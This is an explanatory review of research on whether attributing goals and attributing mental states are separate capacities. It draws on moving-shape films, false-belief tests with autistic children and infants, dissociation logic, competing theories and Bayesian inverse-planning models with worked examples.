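# Attributing goals and attributing mental states: whether the two come apart, and the evidence from autism and from apes

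## The question and how it can be tested

People explain behaviour in at least two ways. Goal attribution means treating something as acting to bring about an outcome, without yet saying what it believes, as in "she is running to catch the bus". Mentalising, also called theory of mind, means explaining or predicting behaviour by states such as knowledge, belief, desire or feeling, as in "she thinks the bus is about to leave, and she dreads being late again". Adults usually do both at once. Psychologists have asked whether the two rest on separate capacities, so that a person, an infant or an ape might have one without the other, or whether mentalising is just a more difficult form of the same skill.

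Much of the research uses cartoons of moving shapes. These go back to a film described in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), which the psychologists Heider and Simmel showed to undergraduate women at Smith College. For about two and a half minutes, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move in and around a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door. The shapes have no faces or limbs. Heider and Simmel asked a first group of 34 viewers to write down what happened. All but one described the actions of living beings, mostly people but birds in two cases, and 19 told a connected story, often about two men fighting over a woman. The remaining viewer described the film in geometrical terms but called the large triangle "he" near the end.

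Take the scene in which the large triangle and the disc are inside the rectangle together. One can describe it in four ways.

- The triangle moves. It darts towards the disc, the disc shifts to another corner before contact, and the sequence repeats.
- The triangle chases the disc. Now the movements have a point, and the changes of direction make sense in the light of it.
- The triangle wants to catch the disc. This puts a desire inside the triangle.
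- The triangle wrongly believes that it has the disc cornered, when in fact the disc is leading it into a trap.

Heider and Simmel asked a second group of 36 viewers about this scene, having told them to treat the shapes as persons. Twenty-seven answered that the triangle chased or attacked the disc, tried to catch it, or something similar. The fourth description hardly occurs. In one answer, the disc tempted the triangle to attack so that the disc could shut it in the house, and in another the disc went in to lure it. A lure works only on someone who does not know it is one, so both answers imply a false belief, though neither mentions it. Desires and emotions appear throughout the reports, and 34 of the 36 viewers explained the triangle's breaking of the house by its anger and frustration. Later summaries tend to blur this difference. According to the abstract of *Perception in dynamic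 scenes* (2019), viewers of the film see agents that have "intentions, desires, and beliefs", but most of the 1944 viewers did not mention beliefs.

Even "chases" describes more than the movement on the screen. Heider and Simmel pointed out that we see a chase when a dog runs behind a rabbit, but leading and following when a small rabbit runs behind a big one. When they ran their film backwards for a third group, the large triangle moved in front of the other two shapes. Of the nine viewers who clearly said who was responsible for the movement, four said that the small shapes were chasing the triangle and five that the triangle was leading them, depending on the rest of their story.

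### Two senses of "goal"

Heider and Simmel thought that seeing the triangle chase the disc seems already to imply that the triangle wants to catch it. Whether they were right depends partly on what "goal" means. The word can mean an outcome towards which behaviour tends. A heat-seeking missile has a goal in this sense, since it corrects its course whichever way the target turns, and we need not suppose that it wants anything. But "goal" can also mean a desire or intention in the agent's mind.

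On the mental reading, anyone who sees a goal has already attributed a mental state, so by definition there is no goal attribution without mentalising. Premack and Woodruff (1978), who brought the phrase "theory of mind" into psychology by asking whether a chimpanzee has one, counted purpose and intention among the mental states. Researchers still disagree about this. *When shapes are more than shapes* (Torabian and Grossman, 2023), a review of research on moving shapes, contrasts two accounts of development. Both hold that children first connect agents with the things they act on, and only later represent the agents' own view of the world. György Gergely and Gergely Csibra call only the later step mentalistic, while Rebecca Saxe and her colleagues call both steps mentalistic. The disagreement is partly about words. From here on, "goal" means the outcome, and a desire or an intention counts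 as a mental state.

Defining the terms does not show that anyone can identify an action's goal without considering the agent's mind. The philosopher Bennett (1978), in *Commentary on three papers about animal cognition*, argued that nobody can. Premack and Woodruff had conjectured that inferences about motives come before inferences about knowledge. Bennett replied that we can infer what an animal wants from its actions only if we assume something about what it thinks, and vice versa. For example, opening a cupboard shows that a man wants biscuits only if he thinks the biscuits are in there. If this holds for goals of every kind, attributing a goal always involves attributing a belief.

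There is a way round the argument, at least for goals in the thinner sense. An observer can use the facts in place of the man's beliefs. The biscuits are in the cupboard and opening it is an efficient way to get them, so the goal of the action is to get biscuits. Psychologists call this the teleological stance. It explains an action by its goal and the actual situation, assuming that the action is efficient. As long as the agent is right about the world, it gives the same predictions as full mentalising, so an experimenter who uses only well-informed agents cannot tell which of the two an observer is using.

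### The false-belief test

This is why false beliefs, rather than true ones, became the standard test. Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, trace the reasoning to the philosopher Daniel Dennett and other commentators on Premack and Woodruff. Suppose someone is looking for food and the chocolate is in the basket. I may expect her to look in the basket because I think she believes the chocolate is there, or merely because it is there. The two ways of predicting give different answers only when her belief is false. Bennett proposed much the same test for chimpanzees, in which the animal sees a key turned or a box sneaked away while the human it is watching cannot see it happen.

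Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner built the first such test for children in 1983. The best-known version is a simpler one from *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985). A doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. A second doll, Anne, moves the marble to her own box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble. The experimenter also asks two control questions to check that the child knows where the marble really is and remembers where it was at the start. On a second run the marble ends up in the experimenter's pocket, so that a child who always points to the same place cannot be right both times.

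The correct answer is the basket. A child who attributes a goal to Sally but no beliefs will wrongly answer the box, because Sally wants the marble and the marble is in the box.

Baron-Cohen and colleagues devised their version for autistic children. Autism is a lifelong developmental condition. Autistic people differ from others in how they communicate and interact socially, and they tend to have focused interests, repetitive behaviour or a strong need for sameness. Many also respond unusually to sounds, lights or touch. Some speak little or not at all and need daily support, while others speak fluently and score high on intelligence tests. The 1985 paper describes autism as a rare and severe disorder, and clinicians now diagnose it in a far wider range of people. The paper's 20 autistic children already varied, with ages from 6 to 16 and verbal mental ages from under three to about seven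 and a half.

Sixteen of those 20 autistic children failed the belief question on both runs. Twenty-three of 27 typically developing children, whose average age was about four and a half, passed, as did 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome, whose mental ages were lower than those of the autistic group. Every child answered the control questions correctly. All 16 autistic children who failed pointed to the marble's real location, where a child reasoning from Sally's goal and the actual situation would point. A child who was not thinking about Sally at all would also point there, so the error alone does not prove that goal attribution was intact. Four autistic children passed, although others of equal or greater age and mental age did not.

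Bloom and German point out that passing the false-belief task takes more than understanding belief. A child must also follow two characters, work out that Sally could not have seen the switch, remember both hiding places, and understand that the question is where Sally will look, not where she should look. The child must also set aside the mostly correct assumption that people's beliefs about where they have put things are true. Three-year-olds usually fail this task, but they also fail one in which someone photographs a scene, the scene changes, and the child has to say what the photograph shows. Nobody in the photograph task has a false belief, so three-year-olds' failure on the Sally task may have little to do with understanding minds. Older autistic children pass the photograph task but still fail the belief task, which Bloom and German accept as a sign of a specific problem with understanding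 beliefs.

Their general lesson is that passing the test is quite informative and failing it much less so. Passing is also less informative when the test is easy for the people taking it. Some autistic adults pass certain false-belief tasks, and *A narrative sequencing and mentalizing training for adults with autism* gives this as the reason for adding films of moving triangles, in which one triangle may, for instance, try to persuade another to get out of its way.

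### Dissociation, and the trouble with harder tasks

The photograph comparison is an argument from dissociation, a pattern in which one capacity is absent or impaired while another is spared. The simplest such argument about goals and mental states is that if a group of people does well at identifying what a triangle is trying to do but badly at identifying what it thinks, the two abilities must depend on different things.

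If people can do one task but not another, it is not safe to infer that the two tasks depend on separate mechanisms. *Double dissociation and isolable cognitive processes* (Chater and Ganis, 1991) gives a counterexample. Many people can walk normally but can hardly run, even though both use the same legs, because running is more demanding.

An invented example shows how this can happen with films. Suppose that understanding a film takes only attention, and that each film needs a fixed number of units of it. A viewer understands every film that needs no more units than she has. Each person in the comparison group has 8 units, and each person in a second group has 6. There are 20 goal films and 20 mentalising films, and the mentalising films happen to need more attention.

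| | Goal films | Mentalising films |
|---|---|---|
| Films needing 6 units or fewer | 18 | 10 |
| Films needing 7 or 8 units | 2 | 8 |
| Films needing 9 units or more | 0 | 2 |
| Score of the comparison group (8 units) | 20 | 18 |
| Score of the second group (6 units) | 18 | 10 |
| Gap between the groups | 2 | 8 |

The second group appears nearly normal at attributing goals and badly impaired at attributing mental states, even though the only difference between the groups has nothing to do with minds.

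Researchers often test each gap separately and, if the mentalising gap is statistically significant and the goal gap is not, conclude that there is a selective impairment. This means a difficulty with one kind of task beyond what a general difficulty with all the tasks would produce. The inference is weak because two gaps of almost the same size can fall on either side of the significance threshold. It is better to test directly whether the gap of 8 is reliably larger than the gap of 2. But in the invented case it is, so even this comparison gives the wrong answer unless the tasks are alike in other ways.

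Loren and Jean Chapman worked this out for research on schizophrenia in the early 1970s. Patients did worse than other people on almost every task, and investigators kept reporting special deficits. Looking back, Chapman and Chapman (1984), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, explain that a group with a general difficulty will fall furthest behind on the task with the most reliable and most widely spread scores, and that such tasks tend to consist of moderately difficult items. A surprisingly large number of published findings turned out to be artefacts of this kind. Baron and Treiman (1980), in *Some problems in the study of differences in cognitive processes*, list this problem first among those a researcher must address before inferring a particular deficit from a larger gap. The Chapmans' remedy was to match the tasks on difficulty and reliability. If the two sets of films in the table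 had made the same demands, the shortage of attention would have lowered the second group's scores equally on both, and any larger drop on the mentalising films would have needed another explanation.

This worry is justified for moving triangles. In *Kinematics and observer-animator kinematic similarity predict mental state attribution*, Schuster, Fraser and colleagues (2021) had 51 members of the public animate two triangles so that they followed or fought each other (the goal clips), or so that one mocked, seduced or surprised the other (the mental-state clips). This division comes from the Frith-Happé animations, the short triangle films that researchers most often use with autistic people. Another 37 people from the general population then rated how well each of the five words fitted each clip. Their accuracy scores were clearly lower on the mental-state clips, by about two and a half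 points, so those clips were harder even for the general population.

The Sally-Anne experiment has a related weakness. Every child answered the control questions correctly, so those questions could not show whether some children had a general difficulty. The results from the children with Down's syndrome partly address this, because those children passed the belief question despite having lower mental ages than the autistic children.

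A double dissociation is stronger evidence because it adds the reverse case. Suppose Ann understands 12 goal films and 18 mentalising films, while Ben understands 18 and 10. A difference in attention alone cannot produce this pattern, because whoever has more attention would understand every film that the other does. In *Double Dissociation* (2010), the philosopher Davies, following the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice, stresses that the two people must be compared with each other on each task. It is not enough that Ann does better with minds than with goals and Ben the reverse. Two degrees of damage to a single system could produce that result if performance on one task survives mild damage and then collapses, while performance on the other declines steadily.

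A double dissociation is not proof either. Chater and Ganis observe that blisters in one place on the hand can stop a person throwing a javelin but not climbing a rope, and blisters in a slightly different place can do the opposite, though both activities use the same hand and arm. Davies treats the inference from a double dissociation as an inference to the best explanation, as elsewhere in science, and illustrates it with memory research. In the 1960s the leading theory held that information reaches long-term memory only through short-term memory. A patient known as HM could repeat a string of digits after brain surgery but could not form lasting memories. On this theory, he had lost whatever long-term memory needs in addition to short-term memory. Then Elizabeth Warrington and Shallice described KF, who could recall only the first of two digits but learned new material normally. The theory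 could not explain KF's case, and opinion moved towards a separate route into long-term memory.

Attributing goals and attributing mental states may be related in the way the old theory supposed for memory. If working out what someone believes requires first working out what she is trying to do, researchers will never find a subject who understands beliefs but not goals. The absence of such a subject would not show that there is only one capacity, because mentalising could still require something beyond goal attribution. But researchers would have to rely on one-way dissociations, in which subjects understand goals but not beliefs, and the strength of that evidence depends on how well the tasks are matched.

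## Theories of one capacity and theories of two

Theorists disagree about what mentalising needs beyond goal attribution, and some doubt that anyone attributes goals without also attributing mental states. The clearest case of a single capacity is Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) compares it with two other strategies. One can predict when an alarm clock will ring by working through its physics or, much more easily, by assuming that it will do what its maker designed it to do. When neither is practical, one can ask what a rational agent would do. A chess computer will not take your knight, for example, because it knows that it would then lose its rook and does not want to. Dennett applies the strategy to clams and thermostats too. In his *Precis of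 the intentional stance* (1988), he counts anything whose behaviour the strategy predicts well as an intentional system, whatever is inside it, but one can use the strategy without accepting that.

On this account, beliefs and desires are attributed together. Someone who uses the strategy works out what the agent ought to believe, given its place in the world, and what it ought to want, then expects it to act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Without the assumption that the agent is rational, any belief and any desire would fit any action. Dennett's rule for beliefs is to attribute all the truths that matter to the agent's interests and that its experience has made available. If a man watched someone load a gun and later says he did not know it was loaded, we don't believe him. Attributing a false belief requires a special explanation, made up mostly of true beliefs. For example, someone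 wrongly believes that there is a snake on the bar stool because he rightly believes that he seems to see one. Dennett guesses that his rule covers more than nine-tenths of what a person believes.

Dennett makes no prediction about what infants, autistic people or apes can attribute, but one follows from his rule. Someone who uses the intentional stance but always assumes that beliefs are true will make the same predictions as someone who attributes only goals. So if there is just one capacity, an infant or an ape that seems to understand only goals may already be attributing beliefs, all of them true. Autistic people who fail the Sally-Anne test may be doing the same, and their difficulty would be with the special story needed to explain a false belief.

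### Goals before minds

Csibra and Gergely, in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998), hold that goal attribution comes first and can occur without attributing mental states. They start from the question of why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" explains the crossing by an outcome that comes after it, while "it wanted to be on the other side" explains it by a state the chicken was in beforehand. The teleological stance produces only explanations of the first kind.

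Csibra and Gergely call the system's assumption of efficiency the principle of rational action. A goal state explains an action only if the action is the most justifiable way to reach it within the constraints. If a circle jumps over a block to get to another circle, reaching the other circle explains the jump. Without the block, that goal no longer explains the jump, and infants of nine and twelve months look longer when the circle jumps anyway. The infant need not suppose that the circle represents the block or anything else, so Gergely and Csibra call the system non-mentalistic in *Teleological reasoning in infancy* (2003).

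The principle supports three kinds of inference, which Csibra and Gergely explain in a later chapter, *Teleological understanding of actions*. An observer who knows the goal and the surroundings can predict the action. If she knows the action and the surroundings, she can infer the goal, even before the agent reaches it. If she knows the action and the goal, she can infer an obstacle that she cannot see. The principle also covers more than the length of a path. Infants treat an action with fewer steps as more efficient, and a detour as better than a short route through a gap so narrow that the agent has to squeeze.

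On their view, mentalising grows out of this system when the child begins to explain actions by situations that are not real. Suppose a woman goes to an empty cupboard for biscuits. The actual situation does not justify this, but it would be sensible if the biscuits were there. The child therefore keeps the assumption that the woman is rational and attributes the imagined situation to her as a belief. The goal becomes a desire in the same way. Torabian and Grossman add that the child comes to see actions as the result of intentions, and that an observer who knows any two of an agent's desire, belief and intention can predict the third.

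Csibra and Gergely compare this with the introduction of imaginary numbers, which gave every real number a square root. Just as nobody has to treat 7 as a complex number with an imaginary part of zero, nobody has to attribute a belief to an agent who is right about the facts. In the later chapter they suggest that even adults normally ignore mental states unless they have reason to think that these differ from reality. The extension explains mistakes and pretence, and it also gives the child new ways of influencing people. With only the teleological stance, she can change what someone does by putting something in the way, and once she attributes beliefs and desires, she can also inform, promise or plead.

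Csibra and Gergely considered other ways the two kinds of explanation might be related. If the two were unrelated, it would be a coincidence that people who accept one answer about the chicken usually accept the other. They objected to the idea that infants understand intentions first and derive goals from them, because nine-month-olds attribute goals, well before the earliest signs of mentalising then known. That argument is weaker now, since by the time of the later chapter they accepted evidence that even seven-month-olds attribute beliefs. They still thought it unclear whether infants under one use those beliefs to make sense of actions.

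The rival account that Csibra and Gergely found hardest to exclude is close to Dennett's. "To get to the other side" may be short for "because it wanted to get to the other side", or the teleological stance may be a shortcut that people with a theory of mind take because beliefs are usually true. Csibra and Gergely admit that the infant results cannot rule this out, and they propose autism as the test. They argue that if goal attribution is only a short form of mentalising, an organism must have both or neither, so autistic children should fail the circle test. They expected autistic children to pass, though nobody had yet run the study. The argument does not quite hold. The circle makes no mistakes, so a child who attributes beliefs but always assumes they are true would also pass.

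Csibra and Gergely expect other primates to judge actions by their efficiency too, but less often than humans do. Human infants look for a goal in almost anything an agent does, which Csibra and Gergely call a "teleological obsession". They suggest that other primates may look for a goal only when something valuable, such as food, is in view.

### Separate mechanisms for goals and for attitudes

Csibra and Gergely treat mentalising as an extension of goal attribution. Alan Leslie, one of the psychologists behind the Sally-Anne experiment, proposed that goal attribution and mentalising each have their own mechanism as part of the mind's evolved design. In *A Theory of Agency*, he distinguishes three ways in which agents differ from other objects.

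- Mechanical: an agent has an internal and renewable source of energy. A hand can move by itself, while a ball has to wait for a push.
- Actional: an agent pursues goals and responds to what it perceives. The goal lies in the future and may never come about, and the movement alone does not reveal it. A man hammering a nail makes the same movement whether he is building a house or a boat.
- Attitudinal: an agent takes something to be true, or pretends that it is. John jumps into a shop doorway to get out of the rain when it is not raining, because he thinks it is.

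The rain in John's case explains why he jumped, but it could never explain why he was wet. Leslie argues that a child cannot learn about such causes in the usual way, by noticing which circumstances go with which behaviour, because the circumstances do not exist. He therefore proposes that the attitude mechanism has a built-in format that links an agent, through an attitude, to a real thing and a description of it. When a mother holds out a banana and says that the telephone is ringing, the child represents her as pretending that the banana is a telephone, rather than concluding that "telephone" means banana.

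Each mechanism supplies the next with its input, so a child must interpret an action as goal-directed before she can work out the attitude behind it. Leslie places the beginnings of the action level in the second half of the first year, when infants refuse food, ask for toys and play give-and-take. The first clear evidence of the attitude level comes about a year later, with pretend play. He reports that autism impairs the attitude level while relatively sparing the action level. He finds reasonably good evidence that great apes understand goals, but much flimsier evidence that they understand attitudes. His theory thus puts the division in the same place for infants, autistic people and apes. His labels can mislead, because he assigns both levels to a "theory of mind mechanism", with the action level as its system 1 and the attitude level as its system 2.

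Leslie later added an explanation of why young children who have the attitude mechanism still fail false-belief tests. Leslie, Friedman and German (2004) propose that the mechanism starts children attributing beliefs and desires, but that to work out what someone believes, children must also select one possible content and inhibit the others. This selection process develops slowly, through the preschool years and beyond. A three-year-old who says that Sally will look in the box may therefore have the concept of belief but be unable to suppress the usual assumption that a belief is true.

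Baron-Cohen (1998), in *Does the Study of Autism Justify Minimalist Innate Modularity?*, suggests instead that infants start with simple detectors and use what these supply to build, or trigger, a theory of mind. An intentionality detector draws attention to animate action, so the infant can learn about goals. An eye-direction detector draws attention to eyes. A shared-attention mechanism combines the two to establish whether the infant and another person are attending to the same thing. According to *Reader of the pack*, a Times Higher Education review of his book on the theory, blind children manage without the eye-direction detector. Autistic children, according to Baron-Cohen, lack shared attention and so do not develop a normal theory of mind. Since the fault lies after the intentionality detector, he too has to expect autistic children to understand simple goals.

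But his detector attributes more than goals in the sense of outcomes. In his book *Mindblindness* (1995), he describes it as interpreting movement in terms of goals and desires, and a desire is a mental state. He therefore separates simple desires from the rest of theory of mind, so an autistic child saying that the triangle "wants" to get in would not be evidence against his theory.

Baron-Cohen argues for modules by citing an academic with Asperger syndrome (a former diagnosis, now part of autism) who had difficulty with theory of mind but not with executive function, which includes planning and self-control. Some patients with Tourette syndrome show the opposite pattern. This double dissociation separates theory of mind from executive function, but it is not evidence about whether attributing goals and attributing beliefs depend on different mechanisms. Baron-Cohen restated the theory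 in *Mindreading* (2006), a commentary on a review of primate research, but did not say which of the detectors apes have.

### Tracking beliefs without representing them

Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill also propose two systems, but not one for goals and one for mental states. They argue that reasoning about beliefs ought to be slow, because almost anything a person believes can affect what she does. Yet infants pass some false-belief tests that measure where they look, and adults keep track of each other's views in fast conversation. People have an efficient but limited sense of quantity alongside slow, flexible arithmetic, and Apperly and Butterfill suggest that people likewise have an efficient, limited system for tracking minds and a flexible, effortful one, and that adults use both.

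Butterfill and Apperly (2013), in *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, ask what the efficient system could represent if it does not represent beliefs as such. They start with a system that treats movements as directed at outcomes, without treating those outcomes as something the agent has in mind. They then add the ability to track which objects the agent has encountered. An agent "registers" an object at a place if she last encountered it there, and the system predicts that she will act as if it were still there. This is enough to predict that Sally, in the Sally-Anne story, will go to the basket, where she last encountered the marble.

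Registration connects a person with an object and a place, and leaves out how she thinks of the object. Suppose a woman does not know that her neighbour Mr Hill is a masked singer. She sees the singer go into the left-hand room, then goes looking for Mr Hill. An observer who tracks only registrations will expect her to try that room, because she saw the man go in, but an observer who attributes beliefs will not. Infants and apes that rely on the efficient system should pass tests about where things are but fail tests about who or what they are. The theory also allows that an autistic person might answer the Sally-Anne question correctly by effortful reasoning but not look towards the basket in advance.

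*Flexible Goal Attribution* criticises the proposal on the ground that infants attribute goals more flexibly than the efficient system would allow. Christensen and Michael make a similar objection about belief and argue for several cooperating systems instead of two parallel ones. Butterfill and Apperly present their account as a specification of what an observer could compute, with no implications for how the brain does it. *Commentary on Butterfill and Apperly's “How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind?”* (2013) replies that to posit two systems that stay distinct for life is to make a claim about how the brain does it. Researchers who think concepts of mental states are innate will find this claim the hardest to accept.

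Jonathan Phillips and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge before belief*, argue that understanding knowledge comes before understanding belief. Philosophers have often analysed knowledge as true belief plus something more, which suggests the opposite order. But to see that Sally knows where the marble is, an observer needs only to relate her to a fact, and to see that she is ignorant, only to notice that this relation is missing. The observer doesn't have to represent a version of the world that differs from her own. Attributing knowledge and ignorance still takes more than the teleological stance offers, because that stance has no place for ignorance. An observer can even attribute knowledge that she lacks herself, for instance when someone else has looked into a closed box.

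If knowledge comes first, apes and young children should distinguish an agent who saw the food from one who did not, but fail to predict what an agent with a false belief will do. And if autism impaired only the attribution of belief, autistic children should have no trouble with knowledge. Baron-Cohen describes a result that counts against this. The psychologists Chris Pratt and Peter Bryant devised a story, involving no false beliefs, in which Sally touches a box while Anne looks inside, and the child has to say which of them knows what is in it. Typically developing three- and four-year-olds can do this. Among children with a mental age above four, autistic children chose Sally as often as Anne, while children with intellectual disabilities mostly chose Anne.

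### Inverse planning

These theories are easier to compare once the reasoning they describe is written out as probabilities. Csibra and Gergely, in *‘Obsessed with goals’*, point out that inferring a goal from an action is an inverse problem. It has no solution without further assumptions, because many goals could lead to the same action. The psychologists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned the assumption of efficiency into a model. A planner starts with a goal and works out what to do. An observer runs the planning backwards with Bayes's rule:

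P(goal | action, world) ∝ P(action | goal, world) × P(goal)

The left side is the probability that the agent has a certain goal, given what she did and how things are. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so we calculate the right side for every possible goal and then scale the results to add up to 1. P(goal) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand. P(action | goal, world) is how likely someone with that goal would be to act this way, given how things are. It is high for efficient actions and low, but not zero, for wasteful ones. The formula doesn't refer to what the agent thinks, so it can serve as a graded version of the teleological stance.

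To attribute beliefs as well, the observer considers every combination of a goal and a belief:

P(goal, belief | action, world) ∝ P(action | goal, belief) × P(belief | world) × P(goal)

The agent now chooses based on her belief rather than the facts. "World" includes what she was in a position to see, and P(belief | world) is how likely she is to hold the belief given that world. If the observer is certain that the agent believes the truth, P(belief | world) is 1 for the true belief and 0 for every other. Every combination with a false belief then has probability 0, which leaves the first formula.

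Suppose Nora puts some chocolate in the right-hand box of two and leaves the room. While she is away, someone moves it to the left-hand box. She comes back and opens the right-hand box, which is now empty. She may want the chocolate, or she may want an empty box to put something in. Assume that, before she opens a box, the probability is 0.9 that she wants the chocolate and 0.1 that she wants an empty box, and that people open the box they believe suits their purpose 95 per cent of the time.

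An observer who considers only goals and the actual situation concludes that Nora is probably not looking for chocolate. The probability that she wants the chocolate and opens the wrong box is 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.045. The probability that she wants an empty box and opens the right one is 0.1 × 0.95, or 0.095. These add up to 0.14, so given the box she opened, the probability that she wants an empty box is 0.095 divided by 0.14, or 68 per cent.

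An observer who also attributes beliefs takes into account that Nora was out of the room. Say the probability is 0.9 that she still thinks the chocolate is on the right, and 0.1 that she has found out.

| Nora wants | She thinks the chocolate is | Probability beforehand | Chance that she opens the right-hand box | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate | on the left (true) | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.0045 |
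| Chocolate | on the right (false) | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.7695 |
| An empty box | on the left (true) | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.0095 |
| An empty box | on the right (false) | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.0045 |

The products add up to 0.788, and the two rows in which Nora wants the chocolate make up 0.774 of that. So this observer is 98 per cent sure that she wants it, while the other observer was 32 per cent sure. If Nora had stayed and watched the move, both observers would put the probability at 32 per cent. If she had then opened the left-hand box, both would put it at 99 per cent.

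Another observer might be able to represent false beliefs but think them very rare, and so give Nora only a 2 per cent chance of having one even though she was away. The same calculation then yields about 40 per cent for the chocolate. This is close to the answer of someone who attributes no beliefs, although this observer can use the whole second formula. The observer corresponds to someone who uses the intentional stance and hardly ever departs from the default, or to the child in Leslie and colleagues' account who cannot suppress the true belief.

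The Sally-Anne question requires the opposite inference, from a known goal to an action. We are certain that Nora wants the chocolate, and we have to judge how likely she is to open the empty box.

| What the observer takes into account | Nora watched the move | Nora was away |
|---|---|---|
| Her goal and the actual situation | 5% | 5% |
| Her goal, and whether she knows where the chocolate is | 5% | 50% |
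| Her goal and her belief | 5% | 86% |

The 50 per cent figure is based on the assumption that someone who does not know will pick a box at random. An observer who tracks registrations would also expect Nora to open the empty box, and only a case like Mr Hill's would distinguish that observer from one who attributes beliefs. All the observers make the same prediction when Nora is well informed, which is why the tests use false beliefs. A test with an agent who has no belief about the facts would also distinguish the first row from the other two.

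Adults do allow for differences in what people believe. In a later study, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum showed people a hungry student walking around a building to see which food trucks had parked there, and asked them what the student wanted and had expected to find. A model that inferred beliefs and desires together matched people's answers better than one in which the student knew from the start where every truck was.

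The formulas allow two possibilities for an infant or ape that attributes only goals. It may have a separate system with no place for beliefs, as Csibra and Gergely think, or it may have the same system as an adult but with beliefs always set to match reality. Either system would lead it to make the same predictions about Nora, whatever she does and whatever she has seen, so even a false-belief test cannot show which one it has. Passing the test requires more than either system provides, and a subject who fails could have either one. One way to distinguish them is to make the test easier without giving away the answer, for example by reducing the need to suppress the chocolate's real location. Some subjects who failed before should then pass if their system does include beliefs, but a subject whose system has no place for them should still fail.

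## What infants' looking shows

Infants cannot tell an experimenter where Sally will look, so psychologists measure where infants look and for how long. In a habituation experiment, an infant watches the same event again and again until she loses interest and looks away sooner. The experimenter then shows two test events and times how long she looks at each. If she looks longer at one, she can tell them apart, and psychologists usually conclude that she did not expect the one she looked at longer.

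That conclusion is open to doubt, because longer looking has many possible causes. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) lists surprise, interest, confusion and preference, and says that infant tasks rarely distinguish them. The paper comes from ManyBabies, a consortium that runs the same infant experiment in many laboratories. Infants also prefer familiar things at some times and new things at others, and *ManyBabies 5*, a planned study of this shift, describes its causes as poorly understood. A looking-time result is therefore most convincing when a simple preference would have produced the opposite result.

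### Jumping circles and reaching hands

In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995) showed one-year-olds a small circle that approached a large circle by jumping over a rectangle between them. Once the infants had lost interest, they saw two test films without the rectangle. In one, the small circle jumped as before, although there was no longer anything to jump over. In the other, it went straight to the large circle. The infants looked longer at the jump, even though they had seen it before and had never seen the small circle take the straight path.

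If novelty had attracted the infants, they would have looked longer at the straight path. Infants who took the large circle to be the goal and the rectangle to be an obstacle would expect the straight path and find the jump odd. A control group makes it unlikely that infants simply enjoy watching jumps more. The infants in this group first saw the same jump with the rectangle standing where it blocked nothing, and they did not look longer at the jump in the test.

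Torabian and Grossman cite a later study that found that infants attribute goals to shapes at six and a half months. In 1995, the original experimenters wrote that one-year-olds take the intentional stance. Three years later, they wrote that infants take a teleological stance instead, though the looking times fit both descriptions.

Amanda Woodward's 1998 study of reaching separates the goal from the movement in another way. Infants watched an actor reach for one of two toys until they lost interest. Woodward then swapped the toys' positions, and the actor reached either along the old path to the other toy or along a new path to the same toy as before. Nine-month-olds looked longer when the actor grasped the other toy, even though the arm moved as before. Infants did not show this pattern when an inanimate object of about the arm's size and shape touched the toy, which suggests that they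 had not merely come to associate the arm with the toy it kept touching.

Many laboratories have since replicated Woodward's result, which seems to emerge between three and five months of age. Predicting an action is apparently harder than noticing afterwards that it was odd. Ganglmayer and colleagues (2019) tested infants' predictions in several laboratories and found that infants expected an agent to follow its earlier path rather than pursue its earlier goal.

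Infants can treat something as an agent even if it doesn't look human or have a face. Torabian and Grossman report that newborns a few days old turn towards shapes that start moving by themselves or change speed. They also describe a study in which three-month-olds watched a self-propelled box move repeatedly towards a cone, then showed more interest when it approached a new object. Responding to others is another cue to agency. Beier and Carey (2013) concluded that infants detect agents by watching two things react to each other, and that infants use a different mechanism when something reacts to them.

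*The Relation Between Goal‐Predictive Gaze Behavior and Imitation* explains that some psychologists think infants recognise goals from such cues, while others think infants draw on their own experience of acting. Three-month-olds cannot yet reach for things and pick them up, and they look equally at both of Woodward's test events, which fits the second theory. Their success with the box fits the first. Csibra and Gergely report that infants passed the barrier test even when the experimenters removed every cue that the circle was alive or moved by itself. If so, infants need not recognise an agent by its movement before looking for its goal, and an efficient route to an outcome may be enough.

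### Do infants attribute false beliefs?

In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon adapted the false-belief test for infants too young to answer questions. Fifteen-month-olds watched a woman look for a toy when she had either a true or a false belief about where it was. In both cases the infants looked longer when she searched somewhere that did not match her belief. A study with an animated caterpillar found something similar in 13-month-olds.

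David Buttelmann and colleagues measured infants' helping instead of their looking. An actor put a toy in one of two boxes, and someone else moved it to the other box while he was either watching or away. He then tried to open the first box, which was now empty. If he had seen the move, 18-month-olds helped him open the box, but if he had been away, they directed him to the toy. They seem to have inferred from what he had seen whether he wanted the toy or only wanted to open the box.

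Surian and Geraci (2012), in *Where will the triangle look for it?*, studied the question by showing films of moving shapes to 24 infants aged 14 to 18 months (average 17 months). In two introductory films, a red triangle chased a blue disc. The disc went through a Y-shaped tunnel, came out of one of the two exits and hid in the box beside it. The triangle turned to follow the disc's movements, then entered the tunnel and after 3.5 seconds came out next to the box where the disc was hiding.

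In the test films, the disc hid in one box and then moved to the other. The triangle either saw this and then left the screen briefly, or left before the move and missed it. When the triangle came back and entered the tunnel, an eye-tracker recorded which box the infant looked at first. This measure, called anticipatory looking, treats where someone looks before an action as a prediction of the action.

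When the triangle had seen the move, 18 of the 24 infants looked first at the disc's actual box. When it had missed the move, 17 of the 23 who looked ahead looked first at the empty box, where the triangle should have believed the disc was. Eleven infants were right both times and none was wrong both times, whereas guessing would have produced about six of each. But the other 12 looked at the same box in both films, as if what the triangle had seen made no difference.

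A second measure, the total time infants spent looking at each box, gave weaker support. It reliably followed the triangle's belief only among the 11 infants whose first looks had been correct both times. But infants selected for looking first at the correct box are likely to look at it longer too.

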